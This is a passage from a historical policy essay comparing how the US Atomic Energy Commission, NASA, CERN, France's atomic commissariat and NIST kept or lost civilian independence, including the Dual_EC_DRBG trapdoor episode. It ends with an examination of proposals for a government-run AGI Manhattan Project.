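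The Commission's contractors employed about 52,000 people at the end of 1949 and 136,000 at the end of 1952. More than 39,000 of the 1952 total worked under the Savannah River office. The following table shows spending for these years in millions of dollars, taken from an appendix in Hewlett and Duncan.

| Fiscal year | Nuclear materials and weapons | Reactor development | Research | Plant construction | All spending |
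|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 167.4 | not separate | 24.5 | 59.1 | 318.3 |
| 1948 | 141.0 | not separate | 53.4 | 134.4 | 462.6 |
| 1949 | 203.0 | 19.3 | 41.3 | 255.5 | 631.9 |
| 1950 | 280.5 | 31.5 | 46.7 | 256.1 | 670.9 |
| 1951 | 351.9 | 44.5 | 51.1 | 459.2 | 953.8 |
| 1952 | 507.5 | 64.4 | 59.2 | 1,082.2 | 1,766.4 |

The columns leave out the government towns where workers lived, administration and some smaller items. None of them is a clean measure of military or civilian work:

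- *Nuclear materials and weapons* covers uranium purchases, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the design and manufacture of bombs. A little of the material went to research reactors. For 1947 and 1948 the column shows a single category called procurement and production.
- *Reactor development* includes reactors for submarines and aircraft, so it overstates civilian spending.
- *Research* covers physics, chemistry, metallurgy, biology and medicine from 1949. The Commission changed its accounts in that year, and the earlier figures probably include some work on reactors and weapons.
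- *Plant construction* includes some laboratories, but by 1952 most of it was for making bomb material.

The Commission's research spending rose by 43 percent between 1949 and 1952, but its share of total spending fell from 6.5 percent to 3.4 percent. Congress provided new money for bombs, so the Commission did not take money from its laboratories to pay for them. Anyone looking only for cuts in civilian budgets would have missed the shift toward weapons.

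The second weapons laboratory, at Livermore, California, opened in September 1952. Teller had left Los Alamos, unhappy with the pace there. He and his allies in Congress wanted a rival laboratory, while Norris Bradbury, who ran Los Alamos, defended its record. The Commission rejected the idea at first. Then the Air Force showed interest in setting up its own laboratory, and the Commission approved Livermore within months.

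The case for a second laboratory looked weaker about two months after Livermore opened, when Los Alamos set off the first thermonuclear device, code-named Mike, with more than 800 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. But the country now had two large weapons laboratories competing to design the next bomb, each with its own staff and supporters, and neither has closed.

### What happened to the dissenters

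Lilienthal handed Truman his resignation on November 7, 1949, during the hydrogen bomb debate. He had been planning to leave for some time, after 19 years in government, and colleagues had noticed he was tired. That summer he had also been through a congressional investigation into charges of "incredible mismanagement". According to Hewlett and Duncan, Truman told him he wanted a successor who would not let the Joint Committee or the military "run away with the project". Lilienthal left in February 1950, two weeks after the decision on the hydrogen bomb. In July Truman gave the chairmanship to Dean, who had favored the bomb and had once been McMahon's law partner.

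Oppenheimer's term on the advisory committee ended in 1952. By late 1953, three opponents from earlier disputes were in a position to act against him. Strauss had become chairman of the Commission in July. Nichols, whom the Commission had rejected in 1947 as its director of military application, became general manager in November. William Borden had drafted McMahon's letter to Truman in favor of the Super while he was the Joint Committee's staff director. That November, he wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Dwight Eisenhower then cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets. Nichols sent Oppenheimer charges that dealt mostly with his Communist friends and relatives before and during the war, but also included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

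At the 1954 hearing, the government's lawyer, Roger Robb, used the advice of October 1949 as evidence. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* printed some of the exchanges. Oppenheimer testified that he had not meant to oppose the Super permanently. Robb asked whether the statement he had signed contained the words "We believe a super bomb should never be produced", and Oppenheimer agreed that it did. Oppenheimer also testified that he had not known Seaborg's views before the meeting. Robb then produced Seaborg's letter, and Oppenheimer had to admit that this testimony was untrue.

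On June 29, 1954, a day before Oppenheimer's consulting contract was due to expire, the Commission voted four to one to deny him clearance, with Smyth dissenting. The majority cited his character and associations and did not rely on his advice about the bomb.

Rabi had signed the statement calling the Super evil, yet he succeeded Oppenheimer as chairman of the advisory committee and served until 1956. Oppenheimer was more vulnerable because of his past, his influence and his lies to security officers during the war. But anyone who advised the Commission after 1954 knew that a lawyer might read his confidential advice back to him in a hearing about his loyalty. This probably made later advisers more careful about opposing a weapon, though nobody can measure how much.

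### What the civilian mission lost and gained

In February 1947 Oppenheimer thought that some atomic power might be available in a year or two. An experimental breeder reactor in Idaho first produced electricity in December 1951. The country's first full-scale nuclear power station, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, reached full power in December 1957, almost eleven years after the Commission took over.

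Military work explains part of the delay. The Commission had hoped that General Electric's atomic power laboratory at Schenectady would become a development center for the region, but that hope faded as the laboratory moved toward submarine reactors, which were highly secret. This is the Commission's clearest case of redirection, since the laboratory largely lost its civilian purpose.

But Britain's experience suggests that weapons were not the whole reason. Britain also wanted plutonium for bombs, yet in 1956 it opened Calder Hall, which both made plutonium and sent electricity to the public grid. American utilities had cheap coal and less reason to hurry. The early designs also had technical problems.

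Basic research started slowly. In the spring of 1948 Louis Ridenour, a physicist and dean at the University of Illinois, complained to Lilienthal that the Commission was failing to lead. He blamed its reluctance to do anything "unpalatable to ultraconservative members of the Congress or of the armed forces". The Navy had asked the Commission in June 1947 to help a dozen universities finish their particle accelerators and was still waiting for an answer. James Fisk, the Commission's research director, had only $10 million for fiscal year 1948.

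Hewlett and Duncan are more sympathetic to Fisk than Ridenour was. The 1946 Act outlawed research grants, few people had training in nuclear science, and rushed spending might have committed them to weak projects. On that evidence, caution and the law held research back about as much as deference to the military did.

The gains were large. Brookhaven National Laboratory, on Long Island, had no history of wartime weapons work, and nine universities ran it as a research center for the Northeast. Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley got accelerators that no university could have paid for. Reactors also supplied hospitals and biologists with radioactive isotopes very cheaply. Researchers used the isotopes as radiation sources and as tags to follow substances through the living body, and Hewlett and Duncan judge that the isotopes revolutionized biology and medicine. Congress might have paid for some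 of this without the bomb, but probably much less.

The naval reactor is the hardest item to classify. Captain Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's program from inside the Commission, needed a compact reactor that could drive a submarine. His engineers chose one cooled by ordinary water under high pressure, then began a larger version for an aircraft carrier. When the Eisenhower administration dropped the carrier project in 1953, Rickover's team adapted that design for the Shippingport power station. The Navy had paid to develop a reactor that civilian power could use, but engineers had picked the design for a warship before anyone had tried the alternatives at full scale. Most of the world's power reactors still use some form of water cooling. Without the Navy, Shippingport would almost certainly have opened later, though the industry might have ended up with a reactor better suited to power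 stations.

### What loosened the hold

The uranium shortage, which had made reactors compete with bombs for material in 1947, eased first. According to Hewlett and Duncan, the Commission received 2,011 tons of uranium oxide in fiscal year 1948 and 3,657 tons in 1952, and the amount from American mines rose from 116 tons to 824. By 1951 Borden, who always wanted more bombs, could see that ore deliveries were exceeding needs. A mining boom in the western states then turned the shortage into a surplus. Zinn's 1947 estimate that six reactors would need 280 kilograms of uranium-235 had been an argument for waiting, but in October 1957 Strauss offered 5,000 kilograms to the new International Atomic Energy Agency.

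Companies were also growing impatient with the 1946 Act, which forbade private ownership or use of nuclear fuel. According to a history from the Idaho National Laboratory, someone described the government's monopoly as an island of socialism in a free-enterprise economy. In 1950 Charles Thomas of Monsanto proposed that industry build reactors to make plutonium for the government and electricity for sale. By the autumn of 1952 equipment makers and utilities were clamoring for a larger role. Thomas's plan still depended largely on the armed services raising their weapons requirements, because plutonium sales would have to cover much of the cost.

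Eisenhower gave the civilian program a diplomatic purpose. In his Atoms for Peace speech in December 1953, he proposed an international agency to spread peaceful uses of atomic energy. After that, American prestige depended partly on having reactors to show. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies build and own reactors under license and let the government share more technology with other countries. In January 1955 the Commission announced a program to build demonstration power plants with industry.

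None of this reduced military work. Eisenhower thought large conventional forces would weaken the economy, and relied more heavily on nuclear weapons to save money. Announced American nuclear tests rose from six in 1954 to 55 in 1958. The civilian program grew because it now had enough uranium, companies with their own money at stake, and a president who wanted results.

Military demand fell only when the services had nearly all the material they could use. In January 1964 President Lyndon Johnson announced that the government would cut production of enriched uranium by a quarter and shut down four plutonium reactors. In August he signed a law that let companies own nuclear fuel. That December the Commission issued a construction permit for Oyster Creek, in New Jersey, the first power reactor that a utility ordered on commercial terms without government help. The following April Johnson wrote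 to Seaborg, the Commission's chairman, first praising its vigorous work on weapons and then saying that "a steadily increasing proportion" of its budget was going to peaceful uses. The Commission's total spending stayed between about $2.3 billion and $2.5 billion a year from 1966 to 1974, so it no longer had the growth that had let both its military and civilian sides expand in the early 1950s.

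Congress broke up the Commission in 1974. According to the Department of Energy's own brief history, the energy crisis had led the government to reorganize its energy programs, and there were growing doubts about letting one agency both promote nuclear power and license it. Military priority had little to do with the decision. Licensing went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Energy Research and Development Administration got nearly everything else, including the weapons laboratories, and became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977. Civilian energy research and nuclear weapons work therefore stayed in the same agency.

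Weapons spending continued after the Cold War. Brookings' *Expenditures for U.S. Nuclear Weapons Research, Development, Testing, and Production, 1948-1998* puts average weapons spending by the Commission and its successors at $3.64 billion a year from 1948 to 1991. The Department of Energy expected to spend an average of $4.5 billion a year from 1999 to 2008, which is an increase if the two figures are in comparable dollars. In fiscal year 2024, Congress gave the department about $50 billion, of which about $19 billion, or nearly two-fifths, was for nuclear weapons.

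## Did other civilian agencies keep the military at a distance?

The Atomic Energy Commission built US nuclear weapons itself, which few civilian agencies do, so it may be a poor guide to the rest. Four other bodies began with civilian purposes and responded to military demands in different ways. The European physics laboratory CERN has never taken military work, while France's atomic energy commissariat built the French bomb. NASA and the US standards agency NIST kept their civilian purposes, but each let a defense agency shape one important piece of work.

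### NASA and the Space Shuttle

In the *National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958*, the U.S. Congress declared that space activities "should be devoted to peaceful purposes" and put them under a civilian agency. But it gave the Department of Defense any activities "peculiar to or primarily associated with" weapons, military operations or defense. The president decides doubtful cases. This division is still law, in the U.S. Code's *Congressional declaration of policy and purpose*.

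Congress kept NASA in contact with the military. NASA had to share discoveries of military value, and the defense agencies had to share theirs in return. A liaison committee had equal numbers from each side, and its chairman could be a serving officer. But NASA's administrator could take a dispute to the president, just as the secretary of defense could. At the Atomic Energy Commission, only the service secretaries had that right. NASA also had to spread its results as widely as was "practicable and appropriate".

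For its first decade, NASA had little that the armed forces didn't already have. The Air Force, working with the CIA, ran its own spy satellite program and launched the satellites on its own rockets. In *The Space Shuttle Decision*, Heppenheimer (1999) counts about 88 major agreements between NASA and the Defense Department from 1958 to 1964, covering subjects such as rockets, spacecraft and aeronautical research. Neither side was trying to take over the other's program.

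The balance changed when NASA started planning the Shuttle in 1969. President Richard Nixon had rejected its more ambitious plans as too expensive, and a reusable spacecraft would only pay for itself if it flew often. Analysts expected military and intelligence satellites to make up 35 percent of future launches, according to NASA's *The Flight of STS-1*, a history of the program. NASA needed those satellites and the Air Force's support in Congress, but the Air Force was content with its Titan III rocket. Grant Hansen, its assistant secretary for research and development, said in 1970 that the Shuttle was not important enough "to set money aside for".

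Michael Yarymovych, another Air Force official, later recalled telling George Mueller, who ran NASA's human spaceflight office, that the Air Force would back the Shuttle only if it had a big payload bay and could return to its California base after a single orbit. Heppenheimer cautions that the two agencies settled such requirements through formal joint studies, not in one conversation, but he agrees that the Air Force had the stronger bargaining position.

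The single orbit was the harder demand. The Air Force wanted to launch over the poles from Vandenberg, photograph Soviet territory or seize a Soviet satellite, and land before anyone could react. An orbit takes about 90 minutes, and in that time the Earth turns 22.5 degrees. One degree at the equator is 60 nautical miles, and Vandenberg lies at about 34.7 degrees north, so the base moves east by

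$$22.5 \times 60 \times \cos 34.7^\circ \approx 1{,}110 \text{ nautical miles.}$$

The Shuttle would have to glide 1,100 nautical miles sideways on its way down, a distance engineers call crossrange. NASA itself needed only 250 to 400. Its engineer Max Faget had designed a simple straight-winged craft that could glide 230 sideways, and modest changes would have met NASA's needs. To reach 1,100, the Shuttle needed a triangular delta wing and a long glide at very high speed. By Heppenheimer's account, the larger wing had more surface to protect and the glide exposed it to more intense heat for longer, which made the craft heavier and more expensive.

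NASA's history presents the delta wing more favorably. It cites engineers who thought the shape heated up less than a straight wing and was easier to control, though it also records Faget's point that more crossrange would require more heat protection. NASA might have chosen some kind of delta wing on its own, but it did not itself need 1,100 miles of crossrange.

The Air Force also asked for a cargo bay 15 feet wide and 60 feet long that could carry up to 65,000 pounds. NASA wanted to carry about 50,000 pounds so it could launch parts of a future space station. A bay that size ruled out lifting bodies, which are wingless craft that get their lift from the shape of the hull and are lighter and simpler than winged ones.

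The Air Force did not help pay for the Shuttle's development. Its secretary, Robert Seamans, told Congress that he could not call the Shuttle "an essential military requirement". Budget officials pressed for a smaller craft almost until Nixon approved the Shuttle in January 1972. Just before the approval, their director, George Shultz, decided that a national shuttle should have everything the Air Force demanded, according to the National Space Society's edition of *The Space Shuttle Decision*.

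The Air Force got little use out of the crossrange, though NASA carried the extra weight on every flight for 30 years. No Shuttle took off from Vandenberg or flew the single-orbit mission. Electronic cameras, which send pictures down by radio, removed much of the need to bring film home quickly.

The harm done by the military's demands on the Shuttle is harder to judge. After *Columbia* broke up in 2003, killing its crew of seven, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced the craft to a series of political compromises and called its design "inherently vulnerable". According to Spaceflight Now's synopsis of the board's report, the Shuttle never met its original requirements for cost, reliability or safety. But the military's demands were behind only some of the compromises. Tight budgets had also led NASA to give up a fully reusable design for one with a disposable fuel tank, and foam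 from that tank fatally damaged *Columbia*'s wing. The Air Force deserves some of the blame for the orbiter's weight and expense, but much less for the accident.

NASA was not permanently redirected to national-security work. It still chose its own missions and published its science. But another agency set the requirements that determined the design of NASA's largest program for a generation, though that agency neither owned the program nor paid for it.

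### CERN's exclusion clause

Twelve European states signed CERN's founding Convention in Paris in July 1953. The text published by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1960) limited the laboratory to "pure scientific and fundamental" nuclear research and closely related work. CERN was to have "no concern with work for military requirements" and had to publish its results or make them generally available. The amended text on the CERN Council's website, *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research*, keeps the ban on military work unchanged.

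None of the other three bodies has a ban like this in its charter. The governments could agree to it partly because they could hardly have designed weapons together, and several would not have joined a laboratory that another member might use for defense. The signatories included neutral Sweden and Switzerland, communist Yugoslavia, Britain, which had tested its own atomic bomb the year before, and West Germany, whose nuclear research the occupying powers still restricted.

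CERN's subject also helped keep the military at a distance, because studying particles at very high energies was far removed from making a bomb. Some early planners had wanted a shared nuclear reactor as well, but reactors make plutonium and governments were developing them at home, often in secret, so the founders left them out. Kowarski's *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* reprints some of the early documents, which come from scientific and cultural diplomacy: a message from the physicist Louis de Broglie to a European cultural conference in 1949, and a 1950 resolution of UNESCO, the UN's cultural organization.

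The clause would be difficult to remove because every member state must accept an amendment to the Convention in writing, so a single neutral country could block the change. The military's only regular access to CERN's work is through its published papers, which weapons laboratories can read like anybody else.

CERN is therefore good evidence that a large, state-funded laboratory can refuse military work for seventy years. It is weaker evidence that the clause kept the military out, because Britain and France had their own weapons programs and lost nothing by keeping such work out of Geneva. No member's armed forces have badly needed something that only CERN could make, so nobody knows whether the clause would hold if they did.

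### The French commissariat

The same circle of scientists and officials had a very different experience in France. Lew Kowarski, who wrote the CERN history, had built France's first reactor for the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique, the French counterpart of the Atomic Energy Commission. The Commissariat's first administrator, Raoul Dautry, was also an early promoter of CERN.

Charles de Gaulle's provisional government founded the commissariat by ordinance on October 18, 1945, to pursue research on using atomic energy in science, industry and national defense. Unlike the law the U.S. Congress passed the following year, the ordinance did not rank defense above the other two.

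For several years France's atomic energy commissariat did no weapons work. Its scientific head, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, was a Nobel laureate in chemistry and a member of the Communist Party, and in 1946 France told the United Nations that its nuclear aims were peaceful. But France was also poor and had little uranium and almost no plutonium, so it could not have built a bomb in those years even if it had wanted one.

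In April 1950 Joliot-Curie told a Communist Party congress that progressive scientists would never give any of their science to a war against the Soviet Union. The prime minister, Georges Bidault, dismissed him that month over his politics. France had no weapons program for Joliot-Curie to block, but his dismissal removed the bomb's most prominent opponent from the one organization that could have built it. In 1951 the government gave the administrator more power over the scientists and appointed Pierre Guillaumat, a mining engineer who favored a French bomb, to the post.

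The decisions that followed came in small steps:

- **1952.** Parliament approved a five-year plan for reactors at Marcoule, in the south, that would make plutonium. The government presented it as a civilian plan. Communist deputies proposed an amendment to forbid military use, and the National Assembly rejected it.
- **1954.** In December Prime Minister Pierre Mendès France held a meeting on the bomb, and the commissariat then set up a secret office for weapons studies under an army officer.
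- **1955.** Ministers secretly agreed to transfer money from the defense budget to the commissariat.
- **1958.** In April Prime Minister Félix Gaillard, who had steered the 1952 plan through parliament, ordered preparations for a test in early 1960. De Gaulle returned to power weeks later and confirmed the date.
- **1960.** On February 13 France exploded its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara.

The French case fits the definition of redirection better than the Atomic Energy Commission does, since the French body had a real civilian program before it had a military one. The ordinance barely mattered, because it permitted a bomb even in the years when France did nothing to build one, and it did not have to be changed when governments decided to do so. The choice of reactor in 1952 mattered more, because once France had plutonium, starting a weapons program was a much smaller decision.

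Civilian work survived and grew. France's first nuclear power stations used the same kind of gas-cooled graphite reactor as Marcoule, until the government switched to American-style water-cooled reactors in 1969. The commissariat has kept its military division and still designs the country's warheads.

### NIST and the weakened standard

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, writes encryption standards that civilian federal agencies must follow and companies worldwide adopt. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, employs far more cryptographers. It protects government communications and breaks into other people's.

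Congress separated NIST's work from the NSA's. Under the U.S. Code's *Computer standards program*, NIST's security standards do not apply to national security systems, and the public must have a chance to comment on drafts. But NIST must consult the NSA and other agencies, and another section of the Code requires at least one member of NIST's security advisory board to come from the NSA.

By law, NIST had the final say. An earlier version of the U.S. Code directed it to draw on the NSA's guidelines only as far as it found them suitable. In 1989, however, the two agencies signed a memorandum under which a joint working group reviewed new security techniques before they were made public. If the agencies could not settle a disagreement within 60 days, either could take it to the secretaries of defense and commerce, and NIST could not act until the dispute was resolved. In *NIST Cryptographic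 Standards and Guidelines Development Process*, a 2014 review by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten wrote that if this amounted to a veto for the NSA, it was inappropriate and possibly against the statute. The agencies dropped the provision in 2010.

The damage concerned Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers that the NSA contributed to an industry standard and NIST then adopted. Computers make secret encryption keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can read the messages. The method uses two public points, $P$ and $Q$, on an elliptic curve, a type of curve whose points can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers. It also keeps a secret number $s$. At each step it computes

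$$s_{i+1} = x(s_i P), \qquad r_{i+1} = x(s_{i+1} Q)$$

where $x$ means the horizontal coordinate of a point. In its usual form it drops the first 16 bits of $r_{i+1}$ and releases the rest. Working backward from the output to $s$ should be practically impossible.

But suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number $d$ for which $P = dQ$. That person takes one output, tries all $2^{16}$ (65,536) possibilities for the missing bits, and so finds the point $s_{i+1}Q$. Multiplying it by $d$ gives

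$$d\,(s_{i+1}Q) = s_{i+1}(dQ) = s_{i+1}P,$$

and the horizontal coordinate of that point is the generator's next secret number. Every later output follows from it. The NSA had supplied $P$ and $Q$.

NIST had two warnings before it published the standard in 2006. In 2005 researchers pointed out that the points could hide a trapdoor of this kind, and in 2006 others showed that the outputs were slightly biased, which alone should have disqualified the method. Dropping more bits from each output would have easily fixed the bias. It would also have closed the trapdoor, because each dropped bit doubles the number of guesses an attacker must make. The NSA replied that no fix was needed, and NIST accepted this.

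NIST added instructions for generating other points, but it recommended the NSA's points, and products had to include them to pass NIST's official tests. NIST staff later explained that the Defense Department was already using the method and that they had thought a trapdoor unlikely. NIST had no expert on elliptic curves at the time. When the security writer Bruce Schneier publicly raised the danger in 2007, NIST answered that it had no plans to withdraw the method.

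In September 2013, documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden described a program to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption. Within days NIST reversed its position and recommended against using Dual_EC_DRBG, and in April 2014 it removed the method from a revised draft, as NIST (2015) reported. By then more than 50 officially tested products included it, though many probably never used it. Felten judged it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a trapdoor. The evidence is strong but circumstantial, since the NSA has never disclosed whether it knows $d$, the secret number needed to exploit the trapdoor.

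NIST could not simply have ignored the NSA, whose advice was sometimes excellent. In the 1970s, the NSA's changes to an earlier standard, the Data Encryption Standard, protected it against an attack that outside researchers had not yet discovered. But the NSA also argued for shortening the standard's keys, which weakened it. NIST needed its own experts to tell when the NSA's advice was self-interested.

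The reforms partly achieved that. NIST put an extra $6 million into cryptographic work in 2015 and promised to disclose comments on its drafts, including the NSA's, unless the law prevented it. In its final procedures, NIST (2016) promised to credit every contribution that significantly affects a standard and to make its own decisions. It also acknowledged that its mission might be in tension with those of the security agencies. In *Comments on NISTIR 7977*, Lange had complained that an earlier draft praised the NSA instead of promising change. The final procedures only partly address her complaint, because technical staff from NIST and the NSA still meet monthly under a memorandum. The new experts are probably more useful than the new procedures, because a standards body that can find trapdoors itself does not have to rely on others' assurances that there are none.

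### Which conditions went with independence?

The table compares the four bodies and the Atomic Energy Commission on four conditions that might explain how they fared.

| Body | Defense named in the charter | Another agency already serving the military | Several governments in control | Work open to publication | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission | Yes, above all else | No | No | Mostly secret | Weapons first from the start |
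| French commissariat | Yes, beside science and industry | No, not for nuclear weapons | No | Partly; weapons work secret | Civilian at first, then built the bomb |
| NASA | Yes, but mostly assigned to the Defense Department | Yes, the Air Force | No | Mostly | Stayed civilian; the Air Force shaped the Shuttle |
| NIST | Yes, but national security systems excluded | Yes, the NSA | No | Yes, but not all of the NSA's advice | Stayed civilian; one standard probably compromised |
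| CERN | Only to exclude it | Yes, in some member states | Yes | Yes, by treaty | No military work |

The second condition, whether the armed forces could get what they wanted from another agency, separates the cases most clearly. Civilian agencies kept their purpose when the military had another source, but ended up making weapons when it did not. Plausibly, this is because another source removed the need to take over the civilian agency. The Air Force, for example, had its own Titan III rocket and so did not need to take over NASA.

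Openness and the type of technology each divide the cases almost as well, since the two bodies that made weapons were the two that handled bomb material. Secrecy may be as much a result of military work as a cause of it. Five cases are too few to separate these explanations. Control by several governments seems to have had a strong effect at CERN, but CERN is the only example, and it also has every other advantage.

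Whether the law gives military work to another body seems to matter more than whether a charter mentions defense. The French ordinance stayed the same while the commissariat's work changed completely, and Congress mentioned defense repeatedly in NASA's Act.

NASA and NIST also show that an agency can keep its purpose and still lose control of a design. NASA depended on a defense agency for satellites and political support, and NIST depended on one for mathematicians. The existence of a separate military agency protected each of them from a takeover, but that same agency made the demands on the design. Working largely in public did not prevent this either. It allowed outsiders to find the flaw in Dual_EC_DRBG, but NIST did not advise against using the method until about seven years after it published the standard.

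These well-documented cases were chosen for their contrasts, so they can't show how often civilian agencies turn to military work. But CERN and NASA show that a civilian body with a strategic technology doesn't always end up putting weapons first, and NIST shows that a civilian mandate and public comment don't guarantee that a defense agency's interests will be kept out.

An AGI developer's ability to keep the military at a distance would depend largely on whether the military could get comparable models elsewhere. If a national project had absorbed all the leading laboratories, the military would have no other source, and the developer's position would be closer to that of the two atomic agencies than to NASA's.

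## What do calls for an AGI Manhattan Project or nationalization ask for?

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that the leading American laboratories would merge into one national project. People in Silicon Valley had talked about a Manhattan Project for AI for years, and *Situational Awareness* brought the idea to a much wider audience. That November a commission that advises Congress recommended a Manhattan Project for AI. By October 2026 the journalist Spencer Ackerman was calling for nationalization from the left, partly because he saw the AI companies becoming part of the security state.

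All three would give the government more control over AGI, but they differ on what the government would want from it first.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought more capable models would frighten Washington, and that the discovery of Chinese spies in the AI labs might too. The labs would then merge, more or less voluntarily. Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site.

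He thought the government could do this without literally nationalizing any company. The labs might work with the Defense Department much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or the government might form a joint venture with them and the big cloud companies. Either way, the result would be "functionally a project of the national security state". He did not say which agency would run it. He mainly wanted to prevent any chief executive from having sole command of superintelligence (AI much smarter than people), which he expected to be the most powerful weapon in the world at first. He suggested that the Senate confirm the project's key officials, since the original Manhattan Project had been kept secret from Congress.

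Aschenbrenner's project would begin with defenses against superhuman hackers, engineered diseases, out-of-control AI built by others, and drone swarms that could destroy American nuclear forces. He expected the armed forces to need almost entirely new equipment within years. Companies would develop civilian uses on their own "once the initial peril has passed", while military uses stayed with the government. As precedents he cited nuclear power, which grew as a private industry in the 1960s and 1970s, and the Boeing 707 airliner, which drew on Boeing's work on bombers.

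The nuclear precedent is less reassuring than Aschenbrenner suggests, since full-scale civilian power came almost eleven years after the Atomic Energy Commission took over. He also doesn't say who would decide that the peril had passed. The Commission's weapons work kept growing after the emergency of 1947 had eased. Officials who had spent years running an AGI project for defense could probably always find another threat to justify continuing that work for another year.

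Safety was one of his reasons for wanting a government project. He argued that competing startups would race each other, that regulators would be too slow, and that a single project with a clear lead over China could use some of that lead to solve safety problems. But he described how hard this would be. In his example, the project's managers see worrying signs in their safety measurements and consider delaying the next training run by three months, then learn that China has stolen their model and is racing ahead. He did not say what they should do and admitted he was not confident a government project would handle such choices well.

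He did propose one early non-military use. The United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with other countries and promise not to use it offensively against them, and in return they would not try to build their own. One of his models was Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace, which had not reduced American weapons work.

Some critics objected to the forecast itself. Aschenbrenner called his main claim descriptive, but he also wrote that the project was the only sane option. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an online critique, argues that describing AI as a matter of national survival makes the dangerous world he predicts more likely. It draws on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who argued that twentieth-century governments repeatedly failed to remove threats to all of humanity because they treated those threats as problems of national defense.

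Aschenbrenner's essays may plausibly have influenced the commission, and so helped to bring about what they predicted, but this is hard to test. The commission's recommendation came five months after the essays and used the same Manhattan Project comparison, but that does not prove it came from them.

Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to turn somber around 2026 or 2027, and some of his timing looks good so far. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to slow down in September, and that OpenAI paused training of its strongest models. But President Donald Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" that month, before signing a safety accord with the leading executives on September 29. The industry became alarmed roughly when Aschenbrenner expected, but the government responded with a voluntary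 agreement and did not start an AGI project. His deadline for such a project is still a year or two away.

### The recommendation of November 2024

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) asks Congress to fund a program modeled on the Manhattan Project and "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This request is at the top of the report's 32 recommendations. All 12 commissioners, from both parties, approved the report. Congress created the commission in 2000 to report on the security effects of trade with China, but the commission has no power to carry out its recommendations.

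They wanted Congress to take two steps in particular:

- **Contracts.** Congress would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and the money to pay for them.
- **Priority.** Congress would direct the secretary of defense to give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the highest US defense priority, so that suppliers would have to fill the project's orders before others.

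The recommendation is short and leaves out most of what a charter would need. Congress would fund the project and companies would carry it out, but the commissioners did not say who would command it. The only official they named was the secretary of defense, who would give the project priority for supplies. They did not mention civilian uses or safety work, or explain what the government should do with AGI after obtaining it.

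Even the goal is unclear. The commissioners defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans in every cognitive domain, then added that such systems would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that matched a good engineer or doctor would meet the first standard but not the second. If Congress funded a program to acquire AGI, its managers could therefore declare success years earlier under the first standard than under the second.

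A year later, the same commission proposed a technology goal with much more civilian content. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) calls for a national goal named "Quantum First", under which the United States would gain a computing advantage by 2030 in cryptography and in two mainly civilian fields, drug discovery and materials science. The commissioners still wanted to beat China, but a manager who neglected drug discovery would be failing at part of the job, whereas the AGI program had no civilian goal for a manager to neglect.

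### How the commissioners explained it

Commissioner Michael Kuiken, a former Senate aide, proposed the idea. He told Axios in early 2025 that the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. He pointed out that both the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program had relied on contracts with industry.

That is true, but the Army ran the Manhattan Project in secret to make a weapon, while NASA, a civilian agency, ran Apollo in public to land people on the moon. Contractors could have worked just as well for either kind of agency, so Kuiken explains how the government would buy AGI but not whether the military or civilians would decide what it was for.

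His reasons were strategic. At a hearing on the report, he said that the United States would be at "a perpetual strategic disadvantage" if China reached AGI first (The Washington Times, 2024). When Axios asked about the danger of people losing control of AGI, he replied that he would rather the US government had it than the Chinese government. He accepted that there were risks "along the way" and said the country would have to confront them. His reply addresses who should own AGI, but it does not help much if the worry is that no owner could control it.

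Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, was asked in the same interview whether a race to AGI called for stronger regulation. He thought the Trump administration would accept some rules as the technology developed, but said he would worry more about American complacency while China surged ahead.

### Was China racing to AGI?

Jacob Helberg, another commissioner and an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI. On the day the report came out, the journalist Garrison Lovely objected that it contained no evidence for this. By his reading, the commissioners mentioned AGI only a handful of times in almost 800 pages, always in passages recommending that the United States build it. He also found basic mistakes, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed.

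The commissioners did offer evidence that China was a strong competitor in AI generally. According to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, they judged the two countries "neck and neck", with the leader varying by technology. They also reported that China expected AI to be central to its future military strategy and had published more AI research articles than the United States. None of this shows that the Chinese government had a program to build AGI, since a country can publish many papers and buy a lot of military AI without one.

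Lovely's own evidence was limited too. He relied partly on a 2017 Chinese government plan that aimed to make the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030 and set a target for the size of the industry. He was right that the plan reads like ordinary industrial policy, but it was seven years old when he cited it, and China was unlikely to announce a secret program in it.

The commissioners had also received classified briefings, so they may have known more than they published. But Kuiken's comments to Axios suggest that they did not have decisive intelligence. He had told his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than expected.

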